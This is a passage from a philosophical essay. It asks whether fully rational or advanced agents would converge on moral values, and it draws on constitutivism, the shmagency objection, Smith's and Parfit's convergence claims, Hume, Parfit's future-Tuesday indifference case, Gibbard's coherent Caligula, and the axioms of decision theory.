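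The appointment example is not decisive either. Hostile governments agree on dates for peace talks, although each side treats the other's convenience only as an obstacle. Korsgaard is probably right about most students and teachers. Her observations give some support to a weak convergence claim about humans, who find it hard to ignore one another, but they do not show that using a language compels anyone to adopt another speaker's ends.

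### The shmagent

Many of these philosophers share a strategy called constitutivism. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) explains that it depends on the claims that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent, and that we cannot help being agents. Constitutivists disagree about what agency is. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified self, while J. David Velleman thinks that action aims at being intelligible to the person who acts.

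David Enoch grants constitutivists their accounts of agency but denies that these accounts explain why norms have authority over us. Chess also has norms that come from its nature, since anyone who is not trying to checkmate the opponent is not playing chess. But a player has reason to make the best move only if she has reason to play, and if the building is about to collapse, she should leave. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent except that it lacks the aim that constitutivists build into agency. When told that it is not really acting, the shmagent replies that it is happy not to act and asks why it should be an agent. If it needs a reason to be an agent, that reason cannot come from the nature of agency, so constitutivism has not explained where all reasons come from.

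Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency includes every other activity, since anyone who plays chess or signs a contract is acting. And a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to play, but she cannot suspend her agency while she considers whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is something agents do. A shmagent who asks for a reason is therefore already an agent. Enoch also suggests that the objector might take part in agency only half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that pretending to act is itself a way of acting, though pretending to play chess is not a way of playing it.

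Velleman makes a related point by asking who is choosing between agency and shmagency. If an agent is choosing, she is using the standards that the question is meant to challenge. If a shmagent is choosing, it is doing something that only resembles choosing, and it is unclear what would count as an answer. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, agrees that questions about reasons make sense only from the point of view of an agent, but denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by first doing something in it, such as standing up, but which is not inescapable for that reason. A soldier deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade is asking whether to go on being an agent, and Silverstein sees no paradox if, by the norms of agency, he should stop.

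Enoch has since answered that his sceptic need not be a real person with a position to defend. A philosopher who argued in a paper that philosophers should not write papers would look foolish, but those who write papers would still have to answer her argument. Ferrero accepts that a challenge can arise from within agency, but says the challenger must then show which of our commitments are inconsistent. The dispute is still open. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent, while Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) concludes that the objection has yet to be answered.

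Ferrero's reply is fairly convincing as a defence of a theory about reasons, but much less useful for making predictions. He concedes that beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency can exist, and says only that they cannot raise a philosophical challenge, any more than a parrot that has learned to recite the shmagent's speech can. A forecast still has to consider what such beings will do, even if they never ask for reasons.

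Ferrero doubts that such beings would behave much like agents for long, except in extraordinary circumstances. This is plausible if agency requires only pursuing aims and adjusting one's plans. Any advanced civilisation would then consist of agents, but very little morality follows from agency in this sense. A lifelong swindler pursues his aims skilfully, and his conduct makes sense to him. The same is true of Sharon Street's imagined Caligula, who coherently values torture. Ferrero himself requires more of agents, who must respond to reasons and also give and ask for them. More might follow from that, though he leaves aside whether moral norms do. But the more agency requires, the less obvious it is that every being able to travel between stars or simulate its ancestors must be an agent.

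### From a requirement of reason to a forecast

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, and anyone who commits a grave wrong is irrational, advanced agents might still want different things. The two sisters could fully respect each other's humanity and still disagree about the orchid. Korsgaard herself expects only limited agreement among reflective beings. She thinks that alien scientists would share our most general concepts, such as "good" and "right", because they too would have to decide what to believe and do. But their exact problems might differ from ours, and so might the conceptions of goodness and rightness they used to solve them.

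The Kantian prediction does not require such agreement, but it assumes that sophisticated agents do what reason requires, which none of the arguments establishes. What Kant calls a divine or holy will always does so, because it has no desires that could lead it away from the moral law. Knowledge alone would not give a human being a holy will, and Kant thought that nobody can reach moral perfection in this life. Anyone who bases the prediction on the holy will would have to show that sophisticated agents lack conflicting desires, which does not follow from their sophistication.

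Kant also explicitly separated intelligence from goodness. On the opening pages of the *Groundwork*, he wrote that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely evil when the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they had understanding. The devils would obey laws because each wanted protection from the others. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he expected historical progress to bring more actions that conform to duty, but did not claim that people's motives would improve.

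Kant's fullest treatment of wrongdoing is in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). In his account, an evil person knows the moral law and feels its authority, but has chosen to put his own happiness first and to obey the law only when the two agree. Kant holds that this choice is free, since otherwise nobody could blame the person for it, and that all human beings have a tendency to make it. He denies that humans ever do evil purely because it is evil. But a person who merely puts himself first can still commit very grave wrongs, and more information would not correct him, because his fault is not in his beliefs.

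Henry Sidgwick pointed out in the nineteenth century that the argument of the *Groundwork* has trouble explaining how people can freely do evil. If a free will is one that follows the moral law, a person who breaks the law seems not to act freely. Constitutivists face a similar difficulty. Ferrero notes the worry that on their view only perfect agents could exist, so nobody could ever criticise an agent for falling short. A constitutivist could accept this result and say that agents never do wrong, but every wrongdoer would then have to be classified as something other than an agent. A forecast that agents will behave morally would be true by definition, and therefore useless. If agents can fall short of the norms of agency, as most constitutivists believe, then the norms do not guarantee how agents will act.

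Korsgaard takes this course. She borrows the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority, and says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. People often fail to do what they have decided to do, and punish themselves with guilt afterwards. She also allows that obligations from narrower identities, such as loyalty to family or nation, can conflict with moral obligations, and she does not claim that moral obligations always prevail. So someone could accept her whole argument and still do something terrible for his country.

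The 2018 defence of the Formula of Humanity explains how wrongdoing is possible in much the same way. Its author describes calmly eating a whole plate of cookies while judging that it would be better to stop. The eater acts freely, without compulsion, but not autonomously, because he cannot explain why he lets himself follow a reason he thinks is outweighed. The essay classes immoral action as free but not autonomous too.

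So none of these Kantians defends the premise that the forecast needs. Michael Smith's claim that fully rational agents would converge in their desires comes closer, but it also leaves open whether advanced agents will be fully rational. One could try to defend the premise by arguing that reflective agents are better at noticing contradictions in their own judgements and will want to remove them. On this argument, the man who cheats his neighbour would stop once he had thought carefully about why his roof matters to him.

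He might, but he could remove the contradiction just as well by deciding that his neighbour's agency has no special value, and if the objections above are right, this would not be a logical mistake. He might also choose not to think about it. The 2018 essay grants that people often have good reason not to work out everything their beliefs imply, because it takes effort. An agent who profits from a wrong has another reason to avoid this question, and a more intelligent agent may be better at seeing which questions to avoid.

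## Arguments that fully informed desires would coincide

Kant and his successors looked for a requirement that binds agents whatever they want. Another way to argue for convergence is to start from agents' actual desires and ask how those desires would change if the agents knew more and reasoned better. A person's idealised desires are the ones she would have if she were fully informed, coherent and free of errors in reasoning. If everyone's idealised desires were the same, a defender of the strong claim would only have to add that advanced agents get close to this ideal and act on the desires they then have.

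### Reasons that depend on motives

Williams (1981), in *Internal and External Reasons*, argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. Her motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation is sound only if it doesn't rest on false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he has. Deliberation can do more than find means to an end. Someone may work out what would make an evening entertaining, or imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it.

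In Williams's main example, taken from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. On Williams's view, he has no reason to enlist. But a cousin who knew exactly what Owen knows about the army, and who loved the family tradition and would be ashamed to end it, would have a reason. The two men's reasons would differ because they deliberate from different motives, even though neither is mistaken about the facts.

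Owen's family might answer that he has a reason to enlist regardless of what he cares about. Williams calls this an external reason and doubts that any exist. He argues that a person must be able to act on a reason, and that the reason must then help to explain the action. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does on purpose, so he would have to acquire a new motive by coming to believe that he has the reason. Moving speeches might bring this about, but that would not show that he had reasoned well. For the family to be right, he would have to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly, and none of his existing motives gives that deliberation a starting point. Williams concludes that the family can call Owen inconsiderate or selfish, but that calling him irrational is bluff.

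If that is right, a cruel man whose motives would never lead him to kindness may be perfectly rational, and the Kantian prediction loses its main premise. Williams's theory still leaves convergence possible, because he says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and that sufficiently ambitious deliberation might change people a great deal. But the theory gives no grounds for expecting convergence, and on his view people have reasons whether or not it happens.

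### Smith's account of full rationality

Michael Smith accepted much of this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his analysis, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do in her actual circumstances if she were fully rational. Her fully rational self serves as an adviser, not simply as an example. A man who can't stop after one drink may have good reason to avoid a party that his fully rational self could safely attend.

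Following Williams, Smith held that a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's main additions were that the agent is free from depression, apathy and similar states, and cares about having desires that are coherent and justified as a whole. Smith thought that this concern for coherence and justification could create and destroy final values. For example, a woman who wants to help her neighbour, her colleague and a stranger on a train may look for a more general desire that makes sense of all three, and come to want people in general to flourish. She might then lose a desire that does not fit, such as a wish to see a rival fail.

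None of these conditions specifies what a rational agent must want. Sobel points out that Smith could have guaranteed convergence by refusing to call anyone rational if they reached the wrong conclusions, and that Smith's claim is interesting because he does not do this. Smith's claim therefore meets the requirement that a knowledge threshold be independent of the agents' values.

Williams holds that if fully rational people want different things, they have different reasons. Smith argues instead that the concept of a normative reason, a consideration that justifies an action, presupposes that all fully rational agents would want the same thing for the same circumstances. First, without convergence, each speaker would use "reason" to mean something like "reason for me", so people who seemed to disagree about reasons might be talking about different things. Second, each person's reasons would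 depend on the desires she happened to start with, which Smith considers too arbitrary to justify anything.

Smith was optimistic that the presupposition is true. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are not at all obvious but that reasoning alone can reveal. He thought our shared use of words like "cruel" and "brave" suggests that we already agree more than we notice. He also said that argument had helped to end disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's, and that some current disagreement clearly comes from bad reasoning.

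### Coherent desires that differ

Making each person's desires coherent does not obviously make different people's desires more alike. Suppose Ines and Tomas run a clinic that can afford only one of two programmes. One would give a gravely ill patient two more years of health, and the other would give ten mildly ill patients one more year each. Ines and Tomas know exactly what each programme would do. Both want to help whoever is worst off and to provide as many healthy years as possible, so each of them has two desires that conflict in this case.

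Ines starts with a stronger desire to help the worst off. She finds that this desire also explains why she wants to repair the wheelchair ramp before repainting the waiting room, and she decides to count healthy years only when two patients are equally badly off. She attributes the appeal of the larger total to years of reading annual reports. Tomas starts with a stronger desire for healthy years. It explains his enthusiasm for vaccination and clean water, so he keeps it as his general aim and uses concern for the worst off to break ties. He thinks the single patient appeals to him only because he has met her.

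Both now have general, unified and fully informed desires. Ines would treat the one patient and Tomas the ten. Each has considered the other's argument and can explain why it seemed attractive. More coherence would not make them agree, because neither set of desires contains a conflict.

Smith's 1994 answer depended on a link between desires and beliefs. Ines and Tomas also have beliefs about which outcomes are desirable, and an agent who believes an outcome is desirable but does not want it is to that extent incoherent. If argument led them to agree about what is desirable, their desires would converge too. But Smith still had to show that argument would lead them to agree, and in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he now thinks he never did.

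Smith explains why with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts his principles and his judgements about particular cases until they fit, and each examines the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. At least one of them may have started from bad premises. But to identify the bad premises, Smith would have to know what is really desirable, and on his analysis that depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want, so using it to choose the ideal reasoners would be circular.

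In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify some reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either fault without assuming which desires are correct, and he calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure". *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes a related criticism, arguing that Smith had no adequate reply to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. This is because Smith's analysis requires all fully rational people to agree, so a single criminal who reasons perfectly and is not arrogant would defeat it.

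### What would count as convergence

Sobel asks what fully rational agents would have to share for Smith's thesis to be true. Agreement about what each person has reason to do is not enough. Owen and his cousin could both accept Williams's theory and agree that the cousin has a reason to enlist and Owen has none, but they would still want entirely different things.

Whether desires converge also depends on what counts as the same desire. Two people who both want Anna to have the larger slice of cake want the same outcome, but if each wants the larger slice for herself, they want different outcomes, even though their desires have the same content in one sense. Philosophers call this content *de se*, meaning "about oneself", and it is the kind Smith has in mind. If every fully rational agent wanted only her own pleasure, these agents could be bitter enemies, but Sobel observes that this would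 be a simple case of the convergence Smith describes.

Smith allowed that a parent may have a special reason to save "my child" from drowning when she could save two strangers instead. Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, imagines two parents, each with a child in the water, and one life-preserver. Each parent has a special reason to save their own child. But Smith also held that what is desirable is the same for everyone, so saving the first child cannot be both more and less desirable than saving the second. Howard proposes that an aim such as "that my child is rescued" can be worthy of desire in itself, even though only the child's parent can have that aim. This may make Smith's theory consistent, but the parents would still compete for the life-preserver.

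Desires can also agree at different levels of detail. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may share only a desire to hear music. Sobel accepts that all rational agents might share some very general desire, such as to live a good life or avoid mistakes, but this would not bring moral agreement. Unless Smith fixes the level of detail in advance, he could answer every apparent disagreement by pointing to a vaguer desire that the agents share.

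Differences in taste are a problem if fully rational agents must converge on very specific desires, since it is hard to believe that perfect deliberation would make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replies that a person's preferences are part of her circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. Fully rational agents could therefore share a desire about what to drink given a preference for wine.

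Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes but not with what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty, and he does not want to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. The sister who wants the orchid to survive probably treats its survival as an ideal, so she wants people to protect it even if they, or she, stop caring about it. Telling her that her preference is part of her circumstances won't reconcile her with her sister.

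Fully rational agents might have no ideals and treat every preference as a taste. They would then all want to satisfy whatever desires they happened to have. A follower of David Hume, who thinks that reasons depend on desires, could accept this form of convergence, but Smith intended to refute that view. Sobel argues that if rational agents do have ideals, they must agree on which preferences are ideals and on the ideals themselves.

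This requires agreement about much more than morality. A man may want to dress fashionably even if he stops wanting to look fashionable, without thinking that anyone who dresses badly is immoral or irrational. He regards the ideal as his own choice of what kind of person to be. Sobel infers that anyone who became fully rational would have to lose every ideal of this kind or learn that he was wrong to think it optional. Smith's account of deliberation doesn't explain why either would happen.

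### Whether reasons need convergence

Sobel also rejects both of Smith's arguments that there can be no reasons without convergence. He says a Humean can disagree with someone else about reasons, as long as they are discussing the same person's reasons. For example, Owen's family and friends can argue about whether he has a reason to enlist. On the Humean view, the answer depends on what Owen would want after deliberating properly. This may be very hard to discover, but it is a fact for everyone, like the effects of red wine on the body. Humeans probably cannot accept that some reasons apply to all rational agents as such, but they can still accept that there are reasons.

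Smith's complaint about arbitrariness could mean that people cannot take their own desires seriously once they see that they could rationally have had others. Sobel answers that sincere Humeans take such desires seriously all the time. The complaint could also mean that such desires do not really justify anything, but this is what Smith and the Humeans disagree about. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream seems to have a reason to choose it, and she still has that reason after learning that other rational people like vanilla. She may have more doubt about a desire to humiliate someone. But an objection to that desire would have to appeal to something other than its being rationally optional, because the liking for chocolate is optional too.

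### The evidence of past agreement

Smith's optimism rests partly on history, but Sobel doubts that the history supports him. Much of the moral argument that has produced agreement was illogical or factually wrong. Speakers often addressed people who were in no position to object or who already shared their education and moral vocabulary, and many persuaded others for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their arguments. To support Smith, a historian would have to find a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

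Agreement within one community is poor evidence. People who share words such as "cruel" already share many attitudes, so an argument between them may only reveal agreement that already existed. The thesis also covers all possible agents, however different their starting points, not just living humans. Sobel remarks that if it covered only living humans, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. Smith agrees about the scope. He says that if everyone who happened to exist wanted only pleasure, that would still be an accident, and the moral facts would be different in a world whose inhabitants wanted something else. Only a convergence that had to occur would remove the arbitrariness that worried him.

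Religion makes the historical case weaker still. Smith endorsed Derek Parfit's view that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether we would all reach agreement. Sobel replies that if this is so, past agreement is little evidence of convergence, because so much of it relied on religious authority. Parfit's passage is a good answer to the claim that past disagreement proves agreement impossible, but it is not evidence that agreement will come.

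### Deriving shared desires from the nature of an agent

Smith has since looked for desires that anyone must have in order to be a good agent. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite, for example, feeds on its host at the host's expense, so a good parasite does this well. Smith applies this idea to agents in his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, starting from the premise that a rational agent is a being that can gain knowledge of the world and realise its desires. An ideal agent has and exercises these capacities to the greatest possible degree. It must also do so robustly, so that its success doesn't depend on happening to have convenient desires or live in a convenient world.

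Suppose an otherwise ideal agent wants to believe that grass is red. It cannot both fulfil this desire and know what colour grass is. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own pursuit of knowledge. Similarly, a person can want something today that would ruin her ability to get what she wants next year. An ideal agent must therefore also want to maintain the capacities its future self will need and to leave that self free to realise its own desires.

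Smith then extends the argument to other agents. My later self is vulnerable to what I do now, and I am similarly vulnerable to the people around me. They might happen to leave me alone, but my success would be more secure if they wanted to help me and not to interfere. It would be more secure still if, on losing those desires, they recognised this as a failure of reason and used self-control to behave well anyway. Smith infers that every ideal agent wants to help all agents acquire and keep their rational capacities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He thinks this supports something like liberal morality, including education and healthcare for everyone. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he describes the result as two moral principles that agents must weigh against each other, one resembling a deontological principle and the other a consequentialist one.

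This thesis is narrower than the one Smith defended in 1994. He now says he was wrong to require that all reasons be free of arbitrariness. Beyond helping and not interfering, ideal agents may differ widely in what they want and how they live. The two sisters could both be ideal agents and still disagree about the orchid. So even if the new argument succeeds, it supports only a weak convergence claim, though one that covers ideal agents of every possible origin.

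The most doubtful step is from oneself to others. I would be more secure if everyone wanted to help me, which explains why I should want other people to be helpful but not why I must want to help them. Similarly, a lock is more secure in a town without burglars, but the honesty of the townspeople is not part of what makes it a good lock. Smith answers that an ideal agent's neighbours must also be ideal, and that an agent who relies on dominating others is fragile because it might have been weaker than they are. A tyrant surrounded by rivals is fragile in this way. But the comparison only shows that agents would be safer if reason required everyone to be helpful, and something can be useful to everyone without being a requirement of reason.

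The desires are also vague. Michael Bukoski raised a problem of this kind in 2016, and Smith concedes that his own argument leaves the content and weight of the reasons to help and not to interfere very unclear. Suppose a doctor can get a frightened patient to take a medicine that will save the patient's mind only by lying about what it is. The lie would preserve the patient's capacity for knowledge but interfere with his use of it. Two ideal agents could disagree about whether the doctor should lie, and Smith expects that societies will always need to agree on rules to settle some cases like this.

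The argument also predicts little about advanced agents. It makes the desire to help part of the definition of an ideal agent, so a civilisation without that desire falls short of the ideal, however much it knows and however well it predicts and plans. An agent in that civilisation might ask why it should care about being a good specimen of its kind, which is Enoch's question about agency. Smith says only that it is not absurd to hope that agents like us will one day behave as ideal agents do, and he defers arguing that his account of an ideal agent is the best available.

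### Parfit on agreement in normative belief

Parfit's convergence claim in *On What Matters* (2011) concerns normative beliefs rather than desires. He claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if everyone knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the relevant arguments, and was free from distorting influences. He was a realist who thought that people can recognise some truths about reasons by intuition.

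Parfit argued that if people would have deeply conflicting beliefs even under these conditions, it would be hard to maintain that any of us can recognise normative truths. None of us could rationally think that we had this ability and that everyone who disagreed with us lacked it. If nobody had it, we could not rationally believe that there were any such truths. Roth-Isigkeit (2016), in *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion*, quotes Parfit making a similar point about actual disagreements. He wrote that people who hold conflicting views, and have no reason to think themselves more likely to be right, should at least doubt their own view, and may have reason to doubt that any of them could be right.

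This is a claim about what we could justifiably believe. Normative truths might still exist, like other facts that nobody can discover. A failure to converge would therefore threaten Parfit's realism less than Smith's analysis, which implies that the reasons would not exist without convergence. But a normative truth would be of little use if nobody could have grounds to believe it.

Parfit tried to reduce the disagreement by arguing that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism condemn the same acts. He compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the principles whose general acceptance would have the best results, and Parfit's argument needs the disputed premise that everyone has sufficient reason to choose these principles even when this would leave them worse off. The argument also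 doesn't show that people would come to accept the versions of the theories that Parfit considered best, and Ines and Tomas show how careful people might not.

A review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this final volume as Parfit's attempt to explain how brilliant theorists could remain unpersuaded if his arguments were so strong. Part of his answer was that critics such as Gibbard and Peter Railton nearly agreed with him. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, also says that some normative questions have no answer. People who disagree about such a question are not failing to see a truth, so he can accept some lasting disagreement without giving up his realism. But he has to identify these questions by something other than people's failure to agree on them. He also needs independent grounds for saying that someone is under a distorting influence, because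 the convergence claim would be trivial if persistent disagreement were enough to prove it.

Even if Parfit is right, his claim covers only the second of the four links in the strong claim, from full rationality to correct moral judgement. It also leaves out beings who do not use our normative concepts. And Parfit did not think that people always want what they have reason to want. He imagined, for example, a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. So agents could share all their beliefs about reasons and still act very differently.

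### The cost of tying reasons to convergence

Suppose a woman follows Smith's procedure perfectly and then learns that another fully rational agent has ended up with different desires. According to Smith's 1994 analysis, she has no reasons at all. Sobel points out that she would lack even a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her, and he finds this hard to take seriously. He suggests that Smith should instead require convergence only about the particular act for which there is supposed to be a reason. The woman would then keep her reason to avoid pain as long as every fully rational agent wanted to avoid it in her circumstances. But she would lose that reason if one possible agent could be fully rational and not mind pain, even though that agent might never exist and its indifference would not reduce her pain.

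Smith accepts that his original argument had this risk. He had claimed that ordinary moral thought is committed to reasons that apply to everyone, and that such reasons require convergence. If the case for convergence fails, he says, the natural conclusion is that there are no such reasons. Some philosophers read his book as support for error theory, the view that people try to state facts when they make moral judgements, but there are no moral facts. Others reject the analysis itself, including Copp (1997), who denies in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that a person's reasons can be equated with the desires she would have if she were fully rational. Anyone who agrees with Copp or Williams can accept that fully informed people would want different things and still believe in reasons.

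Someone who shares Smith's analysis might argue in the opposite direction, from reasons to convergence. She is certain that she has a reason to avoid agony, and if reasons require convergence, fully rational agents must converge at least on avoiding it. But her certainty comes from knowing what agony is like, not from surveying the desires of every possible agent. If she would still believe in her reason after meeting a rational being who did not share it, she does not really accept that reasons require convergence.

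## Imagined agents who reason well and want something else

One possible agent who reasoned perfectly and did not mind agony would refute Smith's 1994 thesis. The strong claim is nearly as vulnerable to counterexamples, because it covers agents of every origin. Philosophers have tested such claims by describing strange agents and asking whether those agents are making a hidden mistake of fact or logic. Decision theory offers a stricter test because it specifies exactly what consistency requires of an agent's preferences.

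### Hume's scratched finger

The best-known example comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...".

The first of Hume's two arguments for this is about motivation. We reason either to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt, and the total would not matter to him otherwise. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another does not motivate anyone who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason cannot produce an impulse by itself, and that it cannot resist one either, because only a contrary impulse can.

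The other argument is that desires and emotions, which Hume called passions, cannot be false. A belief is false if the world is not as the belief represents it. Hume thought that a passion represents nothing. His anger, he said, no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot contradict reason. People may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but the fault is then in the judgement. A man who would let the world end to save his finger need not have made either mistake.

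Hume immediately adds that it would not be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so he wasn't recommending selfishness. He also explains that people mistake desires such as benevolence and kindness to children for reason because these desires are often so calm that people hardly feel them. If he is right, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched may seem confused to us, but that impression is poor evidence that he is.

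The example doesn't show by itself that such a man is possible. Hume's verdict follows from his theory that reason deals only with truth and falsehood. Parfit rejected that theory because he thought people have reasons for acting as well as for believing. On his view, a desire is irrational if nothing about its object is worth wanting, even if the person believes nothing false. He needed an example of such a desire that almost everyone would find irrational.

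### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about pleasure and pain in every part of his future, except on Tuesdays. Given a choice between agony next Tuesday and mild pain on Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

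If Parfit is right, there are reasons for having some ends and not others, and a defender of convergence needs such reasons. But the example also counts against the strong claim. The man has all the relevant knowledge and plans without error, and he still does not want what other people want. Calling him irrational criticizes him but gives us no grounds to expect that he will change.

Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), distinguishing two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's concerns change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a mild one on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to escape. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), a critical response to Street, says it is almost as if a new agent took over his body each week. He might also pay on Monday to move the operation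 to Tuesday and pay again on Tuesday to move it back, spending two fees to end up with his original appointment.

In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, is also indifferent during Tuesdays. Perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history, he goes through a regular psychological cycle and feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk distances himself from the pain of hot coals. He seems less irrational in this version, because pain on a Tuesday hardly makes him suffer.

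The critical response is that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is quite ordinary. The essay therefore proposes a third man, whose mind works the same way every day and who disregards suffering on Tuesdays just because it falls on a Tuesday. To distinguish him from Indy, the essay describes a machine that can produce any experience. The victim must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday if necessary, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

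This is a good objection to Street's defence, but it doesn't show that the third man is impossible. The essay relies on intuition to call him irrational and gives no reason to think he would change if he learned more.

*Examples of irrational desires* (2007) tries to explain his fault as a kind of incoherence. On this account, he draws an arbitrary line and fails to treat like cases alike, and a more coherent set of desires would value pleasure on Tuesdays as much as on any other day. Parfit similarly criticized a man who cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about those just beyond it. A requirement to treat like cases alike would exclude both men, but not someone who cares about no stranger, near or far. Parfit granted that such a person, though deplorable, may not be irrational.

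### A coherent Caligula

Cruelty need not be arbitrary in this way either. Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, whose cruel values fit together perfectly, and Street has often used the example. This Caligula values torturing children. He has no false beliefs and reasons without error, and nothing else he values gives him a reason to stop.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on another of Street's articles, uses Caligula to separate three positions. Kantians think that no such agent could exist. Humeans think that he could, and that he could have a reason to torture. Moral realists also think that he could exist, but hold that he would be wrong to act on his values. So some philosophers who accept Caligula as a possible exception are certain that torture is objectively wrong. The legal theorist Ronald Dworkin argued that realism must be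 more plausible because only realism supports that certainty. Even if Dworkin was right, Caligula could ignore the truth that torture is wrong, because the argument gives him no motive to stop.

The Kantian denial is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Kant and Korsgaard both allow that people can act against what reason requires of them. A Kantian can say that Caligula's values contain a hidden contradiction, but someone could still hold those values and do just as much harm by acting on them.

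Street is a Humean. On her theory, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. She therefore has to defend the conclusion that Caligula would have a reason to torture. She argues that actual human beings are unlikely ever to have beliefs and values in such perfect harmony as his. She also thinks that his reasons would seem less strange if we could imagine him in full and vivid detail. On her view, his having a reason to torture does not give us one, so we can condemn him and would be entitled to stop him.

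Only the first defence bears on how often exceptions occur, and it doesn't show much. Perfect coherence is rare in kind people too. If real Caligulas are incoherent, some might give up cruelty when they notice the conflict in their values, but others might give up whatever pity they had left.

### What consistency requires

Decision theorists have made the idea of consistency precise. They consider an agent choosing between options, some of which are gambles that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The standard axioms are:

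- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C;
- continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C;
- independence: she likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes a gamble that might yield A at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A.

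John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences satisfy axioms of this kind exactly when we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The numbers describe her preferences, and their zero point and scale are arbitrary.

The axioms do rule out some preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity, and a trader could charge her a small fee for each swap, over and over, until her money ran out. The axioms also constrain choices under risk. Suppose Leila is deciding how to improve a village's water supply, and she assigns a utility of 1 to clean water for everyone, 0.6 to clean water for half the village, and 0 to clean water for nobody. She must then be indifferent between supplying half the village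 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of supplying everyone and a 40% chance of supplying nobody. If the chance of supplying everyone rises to 70%, she must take the gamble.

But the axioms don't require anyone to prefer clean water to dirty water. The future Tuesday man can satisfy them too, since at any moment he can rank every combination of pain and weekday consistently. Some philosophers think even these axioms are too demanding, for example because a person may reasonably have no settled preference between two very different careers. Dropping the completeness axiom would leave rational agents even more room to differ.

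The axioms provably do not favour any set of values over its exact opposite. A ≽ B means that an agent likes A at least as much as B. A second agent has the reverse preferences, ≽*, so that A ≽* B exactly when B ≽ A. Let p be any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

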